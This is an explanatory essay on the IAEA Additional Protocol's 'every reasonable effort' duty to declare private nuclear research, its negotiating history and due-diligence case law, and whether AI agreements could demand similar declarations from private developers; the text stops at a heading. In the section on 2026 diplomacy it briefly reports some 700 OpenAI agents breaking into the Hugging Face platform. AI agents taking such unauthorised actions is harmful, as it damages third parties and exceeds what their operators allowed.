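# Best-effort declarations of private nuclear research, and whether AI agreements could ask the same of private developers

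## Nuclear declarations and the private firms that build frontier AI

A declaration is a formal report that a state makes to a verifying body about activities on its territory or under its control. For decades, states have made such reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they use nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The 1997 Model Additional Protocol extended these reports beyond stocks of uranium and plutonium to research, manufacturing and plans. A state that accepts an Additional Protocol must supply most of this information, but it need only make "every reasonable effort" to report certain research that it does not fund, authorize or control.

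Researchers have proposed that states make similar reports about artificial intelligence. Companies do a much larger share of the work in AI than in nuclear research. They build the most capable AI systems and own most of the computers used for them, so private work, which the nuclear rules treat as an exception, would be the usual case in an AI agreement.

### What a declaration is for

A declaration proves little until someone compares it with other information, because the state that writes it can lie or leave things out. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), a handbook of non-binding advice to states, Agency staff check each declaration for internal consistency and then against everything else they hold, such as evidence of what the state has been buying or environmental samples tested for traces of nuclear material. If an entry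 is unclear, the Agency can ask the state to expand on it. If two pieces of information conflict, the Agency and the state follow a set consultation process to resolve the conflict, and inspectors may ask to see the place in question.

Suppose a state declares no work on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the Agency then learns that a workshop there has ordered a batch of centrifuge parts. The order contradicts the state's formal declaration, so the Agency can ask the state a specific question about it. If the state had made no declaration, the order would be one odd fact among many, and the workshop may have an innocent use for the parts.

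The IAEA says full reports on a state's nuclear work also make it harder to hide a secret project inside the declared programme and help the Agency plan where to send inspectors. Accurate and complete reports should also spare states some awkward questions.

Much of the system is routine paperwork. A state files its first set of declarations within 180 days after its protocol enters into force and updates most of them by 15 May each year. It reports exports of listed equipment every quarter. A state with nothing to report under an article writes "Nothing to Declare", which the Agency can also check. If an update leaves out an earlier entry, the Agency assumes the entry still holds.

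The IAEA says the information it requires reflects a balance between the value of knowing more and the burden of collecting it every year. It must protect confidential information. A state can also negotiate "managed access" to a sensitive location, which lets it shield some things from inspectors as long as they can still carry out their checks. Any company with trade secrets would want similar terms.

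### How a hidden programme in Iraq widened the reports

The original safeguards (the Agency's system of state reports, inspections and analysis) centred on nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons agreed to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, and from 1972 they did so under a standard agreement, INFCIRC/153. The Agency tracked where the material was and how much of it moved. Inspectors were supposed to notice in time if a state diverted enough to matter for a weapon, and the risk of discovery was meant to deter states from trying.

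Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, a history written largely at American national laboratories, judge that the system deterred diversion from declared stocks. The system was weak on anything that a state had not declared.

Iraq had joined the treaty and signed the standard agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited its facilities. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had also been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work took place at inspected sites, in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The agreement in effect confined inspectors to particular points inside declared facilities and gave the IAEA little information about nuclear activity elsewhere in the country. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the IAEA could have used its existing powers better, but trace the main failure to the rules.

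A six-year review of the whole system followed. The Agency made some changes quickly under its existing powers, including a 1992 change to when and how states report the design of nuclear facilities. Other changes needed new legal authority, so states had to agree to them. In 1996 the Agency produced a draft, and its Board of Governors, on which member states sit, gave it to a negotiating group called Committee 24. The committee worked from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997. Each state decides whether to conclude its own protocol based on the model. By March 2009, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, 90 parties to the treaty had done so.

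An Additional Protocol gives the Agency information about a state's whole nuclear industry, including research on the fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel), the manufacture of certain equipment, exports and future plans. Research matters because much of it involves no nuclear material, so an inspector who only counts uranium would miss it. For example, a team can design a centrifuge, build it and spin it empty for years before adding any uranium. The protocol also gives inspectors access to every building on a declared site and lets them collect environmental samples at places other than declared facilities.

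The protocol is a compromise between governments that mainly wanted a stronger Agency and governments that mainly wanted to spare their companies cost and intrusion. The lists of equipment that states must report contain no dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The Agency had proposed reports on both imports and exports, with checks on both, but the protocol requires routine reports only on exports and does not provide for systematically verifying them. The five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers chose how much of the protocol to accept. The United States accepted all the measures, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons.

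The lighter duty for private research is part of the same compromise. The IAEA explains that states need not supply information they may be unable to obtain, although Article 2.b still requires them to try.

### Why AI proposals begin with compute

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, often hundreds of billions. Developers set these numbers through a training run, a computation in which thousands of specialized chips process enormous quantities of data for weeks or months and adjust the numbers step by step. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. "Compute" means this processing capacity, measured either in chips or in the number of operations they perform. Running a finished model also takes compute. A frontier developer is a firm that trains models at or near the highest current capability, such as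 OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in the United States or, some months behind them, Moonshot AI in China.

An agreement between states would ideally cover what these models can do and how safe they are, but both are hard to check. Even a model's own developers cannot reliably establish many of its properties by examining its inner workings, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists. Compute is easier to check. The Board notes that frontier training needs a great deal of it, and that the amount roughly doubled every six months over the preceding decade. Big clusters of chips are hard to hide, and their capacity is measurable. A government can also withhold chips from someone who breaks the rules, but it cannot withhold an algorithm that anyone can copy. The chips also come from few companies, and a single manufacturer,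 TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

The Board describes a reporting scheme in which a developer would notify its government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would check that the notification existed before letting the developer use its machines. Only large training runs would count, which would spare small firms. The Board compares the compute supplier to a bank, which must check its customers' identities. The scheme would let a verifying body compare the accounts of two private parties, much as the IAEA compares a state's declaration with evidence of its purchases. It fails if one firm owns both the model and the data centre, because both accounts then come from that firm.

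A developer could also rent machines in a country outside the scheme. Governments may resist because the size and location of their data centres can reveal what they regard as strategic secrets. Some researchers would rather build the checks into the chips, which would record verifiable evidence of their use, but the experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board cites disagree widely about whether rival states could rely on this. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it cannot be done. The Board therefore expects a gradual approach to start with simpler tools, including self-reporting and tamper-resistant records, and it warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

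The Iraqi case suggests a further problem with counting chips. Like the old count of uranium, it tracks one scarce physical input and misses work that uses little of it. If a company found a training method that produced the same model with a tenth of the chips, a compute declaration would not show it. An agreement meant to cover such discoveries would need declarations about research too, and most of that research happens inside companies.

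### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No international agreement in force requires a state to declare its AI compute or research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlined a scheme that computer scientists were discussing. The Board also found self-reporting requirements in legislation and official initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China. Under these domestic or EU rules, developers report on their own systems, but other governments have no right to the information.

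The nearest thing to a bilateral arrangement is a new AI dialogue between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not settle on one. On 20 September, after talks in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) notes that the proposal followed a tense summer. In July, some 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In early September, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their output, which Beijing denied. *China, US hold first dialogue on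 AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first session of the dialogue was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations.

The leaders confirmed the plan at their Washington summit later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The White House announced both too, but called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

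In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said the November leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

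In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi reached a narrower agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His reported remarks did not cover a separate round of the dialogue or the state of the incident channel. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The leaders also disagreed about broader measures, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting.

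Even a working incident channel would serve a different purpose from a declaration. A government sends an alert when something has gone wrong and it decides the other side should know, whereas a declaration describes ordinary activity on a regular schedule, giving the recipient a baseline to check other evidence against. The dispute over chips makes compute declarations harder to negotiate, because Beijing would have to list for Washington the hardware that Washington is trying to keep from it. AsiaOne reported that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

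Companies have no part in any of this yet, and Lim and Kok point out this gap in the proposed alert system. In the Hugging Face break-in, private firms owned both the agents and the platform they attacked, so the US government could have warned Beijing only after one of the firms, or an outsider, had told it what was happening. Regular declarations would depend on companies in the same way. A government that leaves one of its own laboratories out of a report has made a false statement, but a government that leaves out a company's data centre or research project may not have known about it. This raises the question of what a state can promise about firms it does not own.

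## What Article 2.b requires and why negotiators made it a lighter duty

The negotiators of the Model Additional Protocol wrote two duties of different strength. Article 2.a lists information that a state "shall provide" to the IAEA, however hard it is to obtain. Article 2.b adds two kinds of information that a state "shall make every reasonable effort to provide". The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a reprint of the main safeguards documents, counts 144 states with a protocol in force at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them have accepted Article 2.b in the same words, because the IAEA's Board wanted protocols with states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material to include every measure in the model.

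### Private research on three technologies

Article 2.b.(i) applies to research and development that involves no nuclear material, has no state involvement, and concerns one of three technologies. The first is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and can make uranium usable in a bomb. The second is reprocessing, which chemically separates plutonium, the other usual bomb material, from spent reactor fuel. The third is the processing of radioactive waste that still contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, which someone might recover. Research on repackaging such waste for storage, without separating any elements, is not covered.

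If the state has a part in the research, the firm duty in Article 2.a.(i) applies. It covers the same three technologies and four more: conversion (turning uranium concentrate into the chemical forms that later steps need), fuel fabrication, reactors, and critical facilities, which are low-power assemblies for testing how a chain reaction behaves. A state has no duty to tell the Agency about private research in those four areas. For example, if a company used its own money to design a new reactor entirely on computers, its government would have nothing to declare.

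Under the protocol, the state has a part in any research "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" it. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which briefs the US Congress, shortens this to "government-controlled" research, which is too narrow because a grant is enough. The IAEA gives ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing as examples of state involvement. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), the volume of the negotiating history that covers Committee 24, the British delegation said during the negotiation that the firm duty covered all research linked in any way to the state, and the chairman agreed. A government that handed a secret project to a friendly company would still have to declare it in full.

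The word "specifically" presumably means that an ordinary business permit does not bring a company's research under the firm duty. But on this reading, if a government began licensing such research project by project, that research would move from the lighter duty to the firm one.

The firm duty in Article 2.a.(i) also covers state-linked research "carried out anywhere", while the best-effort duty in Article 2.b.(i) covers private research only inside the country. If a company runs a laboratory abroad, its home government need not report it, and the Agency depends on the host state to find it.

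Neither duty covers basic science. The line between basic and applied work is hard to draw, so the IAEA suggests that officials ask whether a project would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help develop one of the listed fuel-cycle processes. The declaration should include a chemist's work measuring reaction rates to design a reprocessing method, but not similar work to recover a medical isotope. Feasibility studies and computer simulations count if they help develop a listed process, so a project can fall under the duty before anyone has built anything.

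### Filling in the form

The IAEA illustrates this with an imaginary state, Ruritania, whose protocol enters into force on 30 April 2001. In October, Ruritania sends its first declaration of private research, which has three entries of a few lines each. The first covers Central Laser Research, Inc., which is developing lasers and working out the best frequencies for enriching uranium. The other two cover projects in the University of Ruritania's chemical engineering department, one on separating plutonium and similar elements from high-level waste and the other a design study for a new kind of reprocessing system. The following May, Ruritania files an update that reads "No changes".

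An entry should give the project's title and number, the sponsor (if someone other than the laboratory is paying), the work's purpose and progress, and any partner organizations in other countries. It also has to give an address exact enough for an inspector to find the site, with map coordinates if there is any doubt. If the work takes place at several sites, each gets its own entry, and a project that ended during the year appears one last time. The laser firm would have to tell its government where it works and what it hopes to achieve, but could keep its laser designs private.

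Ruritania's list of state-linked research shows how projects are sorted, because some of the same institutions appear on it. The university's engineering school is designing an oven for fuel pellets with government money, so that project falls under the firm duty. So does its reactor simulation software, which a ministry and a group of private utilities are sponsoring together. A privately funded study of laser enrichment also goes on the firm list, because it takes place in a government laboratory. An official completing these forms would have to ask about each project separately, and the IAEA concedes that choosing between the two lists is sometimes difficult.

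The report itself is mandatory, even though the duty is called "best-effort". Article 3 uses the words "shall provide" and sets the same deadlines for private research as for state-linked research. Article 2.c requires a state to clarify or expand on "any information it has provided", with no mention of reasonable effort. The lighter standard therefore applies to finding a private project and making the first report, but not to answering later questions about what the state declared.

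### Neighbours of a nuclear site

Article 2.b.(ii), by contrast, has no annual deadline and applies only when the Agency asks. States draw a boundary around each nuclear site and declare the buildings inside it. If the Agency thinks a place outside the boundary might be connected with the site's work, it can ask what goes on there and who does it. The Agency's concern is that a state could set up a secret project next to a declared plant and use the plant's staff, equipment and services.

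In the Ruritanian example, the Agency writes on 25 March 2002 and gets an answer about five weeks later. ARGO Precision Machining, a private company, makes computer-controlled machine tools in a building 2.4 kilometres from one of the sites. Prestige Metal Fabricators makes corrosion-resistant steel vessels for the chemical industry near another site. Ruritania warns that ARGO will need to cover some of its equipment before any visit by inspectors.

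The answer also includes two warehouses where Ruritania Railways, a state company, stores heavy casks for rail transport. So this half of Article 2.b is not limited to private parties. The lighter standard applies to whatever the Agency asks about, even information a government should be able to get easily, such as what its own railway stores.

### How small the exception is

States have firm duties covering most private nuclear business. The original safeguards agreement already covers any uranium a company holds. The table sorts the main items by the state's duty.

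| Activity | Whose activity | The state's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Holding or using nuclear material, including in research | Anyone's | Firm |
| Uranium mines and concentration plants | Anyone's | Firm |
| Buildings on a nuclear site | Anyone's | Firm |
| Making the equipment listed in Annex I | Anyone's | Firm |
| Exporting the equipment and materials listed in Annex II | Anyone's | Firm |
| Research without nuclear material, in all seven areas | State-linked | Firm |
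| Ten-year plans for the fuel cycle | Any that the responsible authorities have approved | Firm |
| Research without nuclear material on enrichment, reprocessing or certain wastes | Private | Best-effort |
| Activities near a nuclear site, when the Agency asks | Anyone's | Best-effort |
| Research without nuclear material on conversion, fuel fabrication, reactors or critical facilities | Private | None |
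| Plans that no public authority has approved | Private | None |
| Basic science, and medical, agricultural or health research, without nuclear material | Anyone's | None |

The rows on equipment matter most for comparison, because the companies involved are often private and need not own any uranium. Article 2.a.(iv) requires a state to report the scale of operations at every location that carries out an activity in Annex I (Mayhew 2023), such as manufacturing rotor tubes for centrifuges. Ruritania also has to report that a company called Central Laser Systems exported three copper vapour lasers in May 2001, with their serial numbers and the buyer's address. By contrast, the state only has to try to report a Ruritanian company's research on how to enrich uranium with lasers.

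This is a little surprising, because equipment makers were in much the same legal position as private researchers. Rosenthal and colleagues note that manufacture and trade in these items involved private activities that nuclear regulations did not generally cover. The Secretariat, the Agency's permanent staff, had at one point asked for the names of domestic manufacturers only "where known", but that qualification was later dropped.

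Instead, the negotiators cut the detail required. An early draft required figures for each plant's annual production and capacity. Brazil wanted these figures removed. The United States said the Agency needed to notice if a plant was producing far less than it could, since the gap might point to hidden activity. Germany answered that orders of magnitude would be enough. The chairman settled on a description of "the scale of operations". The state must still report every such plant, but in less detail.

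The European Community argued in 1992 that reports should rest on export licences, which governments already issued, because many countries did not license imports of such equipment. The final text follows that pattern, and a state need only confirm a particular import when the Agency asks. Rosenthal and colleagues do not say that the existing licences are why equipment got a firm duty and private research did not. Still, that explanation fits the other duties, which tend to be firm where a government could find the information in its own files or draw up a short list of plants to ask.

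### Getting inspectors through the door

A declaration is more useful if inspectors can visit the place it describes, and the negotiators faced the same difficulty with private property when they wrote the rules on access. Under Article 5, a state must give inspectors unqualified access to any place on a nuclear site, and to mines and other declared locations with nuclear material. It must also give access to laboratories and factories it has declared elsewhere, but if it "is unable to provide such access", it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency's needs, without delay, in some other way.

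A state only has to make an effort to report private research, but it must give inspectors access, and only if a visit proves impossible can it meet its duty by trying to find a substitute. If a company used a constitutional right to turn inspectors away from its laboratory, for example, the government would have to look for another way to satisfy them, perhaps by producing records or arranging for them to take samples at the fence.

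The access clause is also broader, covering all the off-site locations in a state's research and manufacturing declarations. A government laboratory can therefore benefit from the softer rule when inspectors seek access, even though the state has an absolute duty to report it. Rosenthal and colleagues note the mismatch but give no particular reason for it.

Inspectors cannot routinely visit places declared under Article 2.b. They may go only to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it, and they must give at least 24 hours' notice. At a declared private laboratory, they may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and examine production and shipping records.

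At a laboratory the state never declared, inspectors have to start with environmental samples. They may look around only if the samples do not settle the question. A team that has never handled uranium will leave no traces of it, so inspectors would learn very little from the samples about the research that Article 2.b.(i) covers. So when a government misses a private project, the Agency loses some of its rights at the laboratory as well as an entry in the declaration.

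### How private research ended up in the lighter clause

The Secretariat wrote three drafts of the protocol between late 1995 and the spring of 1996. In the first, a single provision covered all fuel-cycle research that didn't involve nuclear material, public or private, and a state had to describe this research only "to the extent known" to it. A government could therefore have complied without reporting any private research, simply by never asking companies about it.

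Even so, Germany objected when the Board discussed the draft in December 1995. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the German delegation said that "a multitude of individual bodies in industry and science" planned, paid for and carried out nuclear work in Germany. These bodies had to obey the general law, but most of their activities needed no registration or licence, and the state did not control or guide many of them. Germany asked the Secretariat to make clear which information a state always had to supply and which it had to supply only if it happened to know it.

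The Secretariat's third draft drew a distinction, but not the one Germany wanted. For most of the fuel cycle, a state would report only research that it owned, funded or authorized. For the three most sensitive areas (enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of nuclear waste), it would report all research, including private research. The draft also dropped the words "to the extent known", which made this a firm duty.

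Canada told the Board in June 1996 that it would have difficulty providing information on research of this kind. Japan said that governments usually could not get such information from private companies and could not vouch for the accuracy of what they did get. It suggested that states promise "all reasonable endeavors" within their existing laws.

The last part of that suggestion led to the sharpest argument. At Committee 24's first session in July, Germany asked to make the whole duty to provide information subject to each state's laws in force. Belgium wanted a reference to national laws or the constitution. The Secretariat replied that this would leave states free to pass laws that neutralized the protocol. In October it reminded delegates that a state entering into an agreement undertakes to bring its own law into line, and cannot use that law as an excuse for breaking the agreement.

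States submitted widely differing written proposals between the two sessions. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to drop reports on research that did not involve nuclear material. Argentina wanted to keep private research in the declaration only where it concerned enrichment or reprocessing. Algeria wanted to make the duty subject to each state's legislation. Japan proposed a separate paragraph under which a state would "make every reasonable effort" to report on the three sensitive technologies.

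The phrase "every reasonable effort" was already in the draft, in the clause about places near nuclear sites. In October Germany proposed moving private research into that clause too. States would report automatically only on research that involved the government, and would make every reasonable effort to answer the Agency's questions about private research. The United States and most of the other delegations that spoke opposed the move. But the committee accepted the argument behind it, that general rules such as industrial safety regulations did not give governments enough authority to obtain the information. Canada added that if states had to make every reasonable effort, the text did not need to mention constitutions.

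After the October session, the chairman issued a new draft that moved all private research into the lighter clause, despite the opposition. An IAEA article from around this time said that the text still needed much work and was full of square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. But when the committee met again in January 1997, nobody objected to the move. Private research became subject to the lighter duty, but Germany did not get everything it had asked for, because states had to report the research every year without waiting for a request.

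The opponents' reasons for giving way aren't clear, but one likely reason is that the move eased the larger dispute over national law. Rosenthal and colleagues think private research had been the main concern of the states that wanted a general exemption, and they find little or no support for such an exemption after the move. In January Algeria again asked for the declarations to take account of national legislation. Germany, which had asked for much the same exemption six months earlier, replied with Spain's support that countries would in most cases have to adapt their laws to the protocol, "not the other way around".

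Mexico still objected that "every reasonable effort" was too imprecise and might create loopholes. The United Kingdom wanted a common understanding that the phrase meant a serious obligation, and the chairman kept the phrase on the understanding that it implied a very serious effort. The committee did not include that understanding in the text, and how far it binds a state is a question of treaty law.

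Negotiators had a similar argument over access. Early drafts required states to give as much access as their constitutional rules on property and searches allowed. Australia, backed by six other delegations, objected that a state could not sign a treaty and then cite its domestic circumstances to avoid complying. Spain, supported by Japan, replied that parts of the draft contradicted constitutional rules on private property. Spain wanted a strict rule for state-controlled installations and a best-efforts rule for the rest.

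The chairman's October draft dropped the reference to constitutions and required a state that could not provide access to take "all possible measures" instead. Germany asked for "every reasonable effort". Australia preferred the chairman's stronger wording, but the United States, Greece, the Netherlands and Austria accepted Germany's because they thought lawyers gave the phrase considerable weight. The chairman then asked for the same phrase to be used throughout the protocol.

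### What made the compromise tolerable

According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the committee faced a choice between weakening the protocol significantly and making states pass a good deal of new law to control private activity. The lighter duty let the committee avoid both, and the delegates gave two reasons for it.

One reason for the lighter duty was that governments had little authority over the research in question. Germany and Japan both made this argument, and the committee accepted it. Its obvious weakness is that a government can pass a law, as the Secretariat had pointed out. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that states must enact any legislation they need to meet their reporting obligations. The committee evidently thought that the three kinds of research did not justify forcing every state to build a system for registering private laboratories.

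The other reason was the constitutional protection of private parties. The preamble requires the Agency to respect "the rights of individuals", but the committee rejected every broader exception for constitutions, legislation or sovereignty. A government therefore cannot avoid declaring anything merely by citing its constitution. Britain and Canada had argued that the effort formula was enough to meet the concern, since it does not require a government to do what it cannot lawfully do.

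The small size of the category probably also mattered, although this is an inference from how the text fits together. The drafts had narrowed it from all fuel-cycle research to private research on three technologies, without nuclear material, inside one country. Rosenthal and colleagues call the exceptions narrowly defined, but they quote no delegate who defended the lighter duty on that ground, and they don't count the private projects it would affect. If private companies had been doing most of the world's enrichment research in 1997, the American objection might well have prevailed.

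States also had firm duties to report related activities that the exception did not cover. If a state failed to notice a private company's work on centrifuges, it would still have to report the uranium the company needed to test them, any factory where the company made rotor tubes, and any sale of centrifuges abroad. The Agency would have several more chances to learn of the work before the company produced anything usable in a weapon.

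These later chances can fail, since the company can buy dual-use machinery that neither list covers. It could also sell its design to a customer abroad, and the state would have no export to report because Annex II lists equipment and materials, not drawings.

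## What "every reasonable effort" obliges a state to do

The protocol does not define "every reasonable effort", and no international court appears to have ruled on what Article 2.b requires. To work out what a state must do, it helps to compare the phrase with the two duties the drafters could have written instead, and then with similar duties that courts have interpreted.

### One laboratory under three duties

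Suppose a company pays its own scientists to study how to enrich uranium with lasers. They use no uranium and have told nobody in government, and the state's next declaration leaves the project out. Whether the state has broken the agreement depends on how strong its duty is.

The weakest duty, as in the Secretariat's first draft, is to report only what the state happens to know. A state breaches the firm duty if the information is missing, whatever the reason. The best-effort duty in Article 2.b falls between these two, since the state must try to find out what private laboratories are doing and then report what it learns.

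| What happened | Duty to report what it knows | Duty to make every reasonable effort | Duty to provide the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry knew of the project and left it out | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| The ministry never asked, so it did not know | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| The ministry searched properly, but the company hid the project | No breach | No breach | Breach |

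A government that only has to report what it knows benefits from staying ignorant. Surveying companies would give it more to declare, more entries to update every May and more questions from inspectors. The best-effort duty removes this benefit, because a government that chose not to ask has made no effort. The IAEA excuses a state from supplying information beyond its reach, but a government can hardly use that excuse for information it never requested.

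However, if a company hides its project from a competent search, the state has fully met its duty even though the Agency still knows nothing about the laboratory.

### How courts judge effort

International lawyers call a duty to try an obligation of conduct, which a court judges by how the state behaved. They distinguish it from an obligation of result, a duty to achieve something, which a court judges by what happened. To decide whether a state tried hard enough when regulating private parties, courts use "due diligence", the standard of care that international law expects of it.

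The main rulings concern genocide, river pollution, seabed mining and climate change, so they apply to nuclear declarations only by analogy. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, also warned in the genocide case that duties of this kind vary with the wording of each treaty, and that it was not laying down a rule for all of them.

That case arose from the massacre of Muslim men at Srebrenica in July 1995 by Bosnian Serb forces. The ICJ (2007) found that neighbouring Yugoslavia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, though it was not complicit in it. The Court held that a state must "employ all means reasonably available" to it to prevent genocide, but does not have to succeed. Yugoslavia's leaders had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs and could hardly have been unaware of the danger. They said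 they were powerless, but could not show that they had taken any initiative.

The Court also held that a state cannot escape responsibility by proving that its efforts would have failed anyway. By analogy, a ministry could not justify skipping its survey of private companies by showing that they would have ignored it.

In Pulp Mills, the ICJ (2010) considered two private companies' plans to build mills on the Uruguayan side of the River Uruguay, which Uruguay shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required both countries to prevent pollution of the river, and the Court held that this was a duty of due diligence. Each state had to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor public and private operators. The Court said a state would also fail to exercise due diligence if it planned works that could affect the river without first assessing their effects.

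Deep-sea mining is perhaps a closer parallel to a government reporting on its companies. A company that wants to mine the international seabed, which lawyers call "the Area", needs a state to sponsor it, and the sponsor has to "ensure" that the company follows the rules. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from a chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal, treats even this duty as an obligation of conduct. The sponsor must "exercise best possible efforts" and "do the utmost", but it is not automatically liable if the company breaks a rule.

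The chamber explained that treaties use such duties because it would be unreasonable to make a state answer for every violation by anyone under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to let the state say that private conduct has nothing to do with it. Committee 24 had much the same problem with private research. The comparison is imperfect because a sponsoring state has chosen to vouch for a particular company, while a government making a nuclear declaration may never have heard of the laboratory it is supposed to find. "The utmost" also sounds more demanding than "every reasonable effort".

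The ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, applied the same standard to greenhouse gases. A University of Auckland note traces the opinion's test, "all means reasonably available", to earlier case law and adds that the Court called the standard for climate change "stringent". According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States' legal obligations*, states' obligations include regulating private actors.

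### What makes the standard stricter

A state must take more care when the activity is more dangerous. In its seabed opinion, ITLOS said that riskier activities call for a more severe standard, and that prospecting is generally less risky than exploration, which is less risky than mining. Article 2.b covers only the three kinds of research that negotiators thought most sensitive, so the standard should be fairly high for all of them. Even so, a government with few officials to spare would do better to follow up an unanswered letter about centrifuges than one about a paper study of waste treatment.

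A state's capacity also matters, but the rulings differ on how much. In the genocide case, the ICJ gave great weight to a state's ability to influence the people concerned, which varies from one state to another. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that the climate opinion ties diligence under the Paris Agreement to states' "respective capabilities". But Poisel finds in *Deep Seabed Mining* that the seabed opinion set the highest standards for every sponsoring state, rich or poor.

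For declarations, this disagreement probably matters less than it seems. Writing to every university and company with the relevant expertise is cheap, so lack of money would be a weak excuse for not doing it. It would be a better excuse for not employing analysts to read patents in several languages. A government also has more influence over some companies than others, and an official can reasonably expect a reply from a company that depends on public contracts for most of its income.

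The standard rises further with what a government knows or ought to know. Under the genocide ruling, a state must act from the moment it learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. A general circular to industry might be enough in an ordinary year, but if customs officers report that a small company has imported equipment suited to laser enrichment, the government has a reason to ask that company specific questions. ITLOS observed that new scientific or technological knowledge can make once-adequate measures inadequate, and the same might be true of search methods. A government that relied on a paper directory of laboratories in 1998 would have trouble defending that method today.

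### Does reasonable effort include passing a law?

A government may ask for a reply, get none, and then find that it has no legal power to require one. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its internal law "as justification for its failure to perform a treaty".

The ICJ applied this rule in Pulp Mills. The 1975 treaty required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission about planned works, and to notify Argentina through the commission, before authorizing them. Uruguay followed a decree that let its environment ministry authorize a mill without doing either, and the Court held that Uruguay had wrongly put its own legislation ahead of the treaty.

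Uruguay had a firm duty to inform and notify, so it was clear what the treaty required. Under a best-effort duty, someone must first decide how much effort counts as performance. If a state only has to use the powers it already has, a government that has used them all has performed the treaty and needs no excuse. If the state must also seek new powers, a government that says "our law does not let us ask" is making the excuse that Article 27 forbids. Article 27 therefore does not settle which reading is right.

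The main argument for the narrow reading, under which a state need only use its existing powers, comes from the clause's purpose. If the committee chose a lighter duty because governments lacked authority over private research, it would be odd for the clause to oblige every government to acquire that authority. Article 2.b also doesn't mention laws, whereas the seabed treaty expressly refers to the "laws and regulations" that a sponsoring state should adopt.

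Supporters of the broad reading can point out that the committee kept Japan's idea of reasonable effort but dropped the limit to existing laws that Japan had attached to it. Rosenthal and colleagues hold that states must pass any laws they need to meet their obligations, but this doesn't quite settle the matter because it leaves open what the obligation in Article 2.b is. In Pulp Mills, however, the ICJ treated adopting rules as an ordinary part of due diligence, which also helps the broad reading.

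The broad reading would not turn Article 2.b into a firm duty either. If a state had a law that compelled answers, and a company lied convincingly, the state would still be in compliance as long as it had no reason to suspect the lie, whereas under a firm duty it would be in breach.

The word "reasonable" suggests an answer between the two readings, depending on whether the state needs a law and how extensive that law would have to be. If companies answer voluntarily, the government need not compel them. If they repeatedly refuse, a short law requiring companies and universities to answer questions about the three listed technologies seems a reasonable step and hardly a substantial expansion of state control. A licensing system for every private laboratory would be much harder to justify as a reasonable effort, and it is the kind of burden the committee was trying to avoid. This is an inference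 from the text and its history, and a state could argue in good faith for the narrow reading.

### Six hard cases

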